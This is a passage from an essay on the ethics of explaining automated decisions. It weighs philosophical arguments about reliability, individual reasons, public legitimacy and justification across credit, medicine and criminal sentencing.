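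Vredenburgh rejects the objection that evidence of a mistake would do just as well as an explanation, citing the case of Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw the significance and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father with that expertise. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one. She needs to know why the employer uses the rule, as well as what the rule is.

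To plan ahead, people also need to know what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about. A lender would therefore tell an applicant its rules and what tends to make people better at repaying loans. A counterfactual describes only what would change the model's output.

Vredenburgh does not think institutions have to reconstruct each decision in detail. Her example is Robodebt, an Australian system for recovering welfare payments. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in the first six months and nothing in the next six, when she claimed benefits. The system would assume she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work and send her a bill. One sentence about the averaging would be enough to show the worker the mistake, without the code or anybody's private motives.

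This works because Robodebt followed a short rule. For complex models, Vredenburgh relies on simpler models that approximate them, and she thinks these explanations take few resources to produce. But Rudin's objection to approximations applies to them too, so Vredenburgh's argument may require institutions to use systems whose rules they can state.

In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg deny that people have a right to an explanation in most cases. They consider several versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. According to MINT Research's summary, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Feasibility is a real problem, but a weak excuse for a lender that could have chosen a simpler model.

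### Reasons owed to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, focuses more on everyone who lives under the system than on the person refused. He thinks people who govern others must use their power for good ends, in the right way, and with the authority to use it. A wise and kind dictator might use his power for good ends, but people would still have good reason to overthrow him.

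Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent citizens can find out whether it meets the other conditions for legitimacy. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish but cannot prove that anybody appointed him. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority. Similarly, officials who use a model must be able to show who authorised it, which rules it applies and what data it uses. They need not explain every decision in advance, as long as they could explain one if somebody asked.

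They should also be able to show that a decision was robust, meaning that it didn't depend on a trivial detail or an arbitrary choice. Suppose the lender had found a second formula, S = 2I − 3D + Y, with the same threshold of 5 and exactly the same accuracy as its own. The refused applicant would score 6 − 1.8 + 1 = 5.2 and get the loan. If an engineer chose between the two formulas by tossing a coin, her refusal depended on the toss, and nobody could tell that from the accuracy figures.

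Lazar accepts that a patient might sensibly prefer an unexplained treatment if it works better. He thinks this is reasonable in medicine because researchers can check the results in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to get well. These conditions are often missing elsewhere. For example, Lazar thinks randomised trials would be out of the question for bail predictions.

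Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, doubts that Lazar's conditions are demanding enough. When British school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the government used an algorithm that predicted grades partly from each school's past results. It gave almost 40% of students lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk argues that the system met Lazar's conditions, because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules and it did not discriminate on legally protected grounds. People protested because they thought the rule was unfair. Lazar could reply that they were able to protest because the government had explained the rule, as he requires, but he would need a further standard to say whether they were right.

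### Explaining a decision and justifying its rule

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that knowing how a model works does not show that its rule is justified. In Pamuk's account, they separate two problems that people often confuse. An inscrutable model is too complicated for anyone to follow, while a nonintuitive model is one that people can follow without seeing why its factors should matter.

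A very simple model can be nonintuitive. Suppose a lender takes a point off the credit score of anyone who applies after midnight, because such borrowers default more often. An applicant can follow the subtraction and still have no idea what the time has to do with her. Even if the statistical link is real, the lender has not yet shown that it is fair to refuse a nurse who applies after a late shift.

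Pamuk thinks technical explanations focus on individual decisions and the rules behind them, but the public needs a justification of the whole system. Officials should have to defend the goal they set for it, how well they trained it to meet that goal, and its effects on different groups. The school grades algorithm made more sense to the public once the government disclosed that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation. The protests that followed ended with the head of the exam regulator resigning.

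Babic and colleagues argue that people subject to automated decisions should have a right to a justification instead of an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. For example, a man who fears that he has a blood-borne disease donates blood because the clinic will test it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have seen his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Babic and colleagues think the explanation methods LIME and SHAP are meant to reveal the equivalent of a model's motives but fail to do so. They would rather have people give moral reasons for the decision, which others could review as an appeal judge reviews a trial judge's stated reasons, without trying to work out her actual motives.

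The comparison with appeals is less helpful than it looks, because an appeal court has the trial record and can check what the trial judge did as well as what she wrote. Babic and colleagues also accept that evidence of a bribe would matter, so motives become relevant once there is reason to suspect them. If the lender had to give only a justification, it could offer the refused applicant excellent reasons for turning down people with a debt ratio of 0.6, and she might never learn that hers was 0.4. Lazar adds that people may need an explanation most when a decision was unjustified.

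*The Case Against Explainability* identifies four purposes that giving reasons serves in law: it improves decisions, supports due process, respects people as agents and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Having to write down reasons improves a judge's decisions because it tends to make her think more carefully, but the prospect of someone reading an explanation has no such effect on a model. The paper concludes that explanations of AI decisions serve only the last purpose well. Serving that purpose alone is worrying because it makes people more willing to accept a decision whether or not it is right.

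This is probably too pessimistic about the people behind the model. Somebody at the lender chose the weight of 5, and she might have chosen more carefully if she had known she would have to defend it. That pressure works only if the duty to give reasons covers the formula itself, because a duty to report how the formula treated each applicant might not affect her choice.

### Accurate systems that make decisions worse

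Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only results matter, but points out that in high-stakes settings a person usually acts on a model's output, so the decision may not be as accurate as the model. In one experiment, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews on their own were right 55.5% of the time. Those who had advice from a system that was right 86% of the time were right only 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed.

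People can rely on a system too much. In one study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse and spent less time on each candidate than those whose system was 75% accurate.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who judges a model by its test score, but a defender of reliability can easily reply that we should test the recruiter and the model together. Buijsman concedes that the objection disappears if the pair does better than the recruiter alone. The experiments also show that accuracy can fail to improve decisions, but they don't show that explanations would fix this. Buijsman admits that current explanation methods barely help, and suggests this is because they don't give people any real understanding. He may be right, but then the case for requiring explanations rests largely on methods that don't exist yet.

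Some evidence suggests that explanations make people more alert. In an experiment with reasoning puzzles, people whose chatbot gave only answers relied on it more than people who also saw explanations. When the chatbot began making more mistakes, the people who saw only answers kept relying on it as much as before.

Buijsman proposes keeping the opaque model out of the decision that needs explaining. One system for sepsis suggests which tests to run next, and the doctor bases the diagnosis on the results. A health insurer automatically pays claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who judge them without using the model. Employees can therefore explain every refusal, and people whose claims are paid don't need an explanation.

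A lender could do the same by approving high scorers automatically and having officers decide the other cases without seeing the score. A refused applicant would then get reasons from a person, who could also listen to her side. But the officer would know that the model had not approved her, and might look for a reason to refuse her. The lender would also lose the model's accuracy in the difficult cases, where it might have been most useful.

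### Whether machines should explain more than people do

John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether critics of opaque algorithms were applying a double standard. People cannot fully explain their own decisions either, and often make up a reason afterwards.

Lazar replies that institutions do not need people to explain their own psychology. An official can say which procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her to decide. He thinks the people responsible for an algorithm could answer the same questions. Both kinds of decision-maker would then owe an account of the same things, which removes much of the supposed double standard.

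People and AI systems are good at different parts of explaining a decision, as Doshi-Velez and her colleagues set out in their 2017 paper. A person can answer a question that nobody anticipated, but the answer may be wrong or shaped to please whoever is asking. A program isn't subject to that pressure and can repeat its calculation exactly, but somebody must have designed it to produce explanations and kept the data needed for them. The paper recommended holding AI systems to roughly the standard that people already meet, at least for now.

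Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations. Scale is one good reason to agree. A prejudiced loan officer can harm the applicants she deals with, but Lazar points out that the head of the company that sells COMPAS could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to change how the software measures fairness. Vredenburgh adds that explanations of algorithms are easier to produce, so the requirements should be at least as strict as those for people. It is certainly easier to rerun a model with one input changed than to get an honest answer from a defensive official.

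Human decision-makers do not all have to explain themselves to the same degree. Jurors give no reasons for a verdict, even though it can send someone to prison. *The Case Against Explainability* notes that the law restrains them instead by making them deliberate together. An algorithm could likewise have to explain less if another safeguard restrained it as effectively as deliberation restrains a jury. Running twelve copies of the same model would not provide that safeguard, because every copy would make the same mistakes.

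### Medicine, credit and sentencing

The main arguments rest on premises that are true in some settings and false in others.

| Argument | Medicine | Credit | Criminal sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability is enough | Strong where trials can compare the system with usual care | Weaker, because lenders rarely learn whether refused applicants would have repaid | Fails, because no later event shows that a sentence was the right length |
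| People need reasons to direct their lives | Weak for a diagnosis, which nobody can change by following a rule; stronger for choosing a treatment | Strong, because applicants can correct their records and plan | Strong for contesting a score, but nobody can change his age or past arrests |
| Those who govern owe the public reasons | Weak for one doctor's advice; strong for a rule that allocates organs | Depends on whether people can realistically borrow elsewhere | Strong, because the court uses the power of the state |
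| The rule needs its own justification | A good trial may supply it | A link with repayment may not be enough if the factor is unfair | A link with rearrest does not show what someone deserves |
| Accurate advice can worsen decisions | Testable, by studying doctors who use the system | Does not apply if nobody reviews the output | Applies, but there is no agreed measure of a better sentence |

Even in medicine, a system that gets good results can still owe people some information. A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to know its risks and the alternatives, although she may not need to know how a model found her tumour. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual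 Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes treating explicability as a prima facie duty, meaning one that a stronger duty can override. Saving more lives is plausibly a stronger duty, if a trial has shown that the opaque system does so.

A lender will find it harder to claim such an exception. It could test its refusals by approving a random sample of them. Lazar's worry about verification is therefore less serious in credit than in bail, but his worry about interests is more serious. The lender can profit by refusing an applicant who would probably have repaid, so a model may be very reliable at protecting the lender's money without serving the applicant at all. Whether the lender also governs the applicant, in Lazar's sense, depends on the market. One bank among fifty hardly does, but an agency whose scores nearly every bank follows comes much closer.

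The reliability argument is weakest in sentencing because a sentence is a judgment about what someone deserves, not a prediction. A perfect forecast of who would be arrested again could help a judge decide whom to supervise, but not how many years a man deserves for fleeing a traffic officer. A man sentenced to six years for that would still be entitled to ask why.
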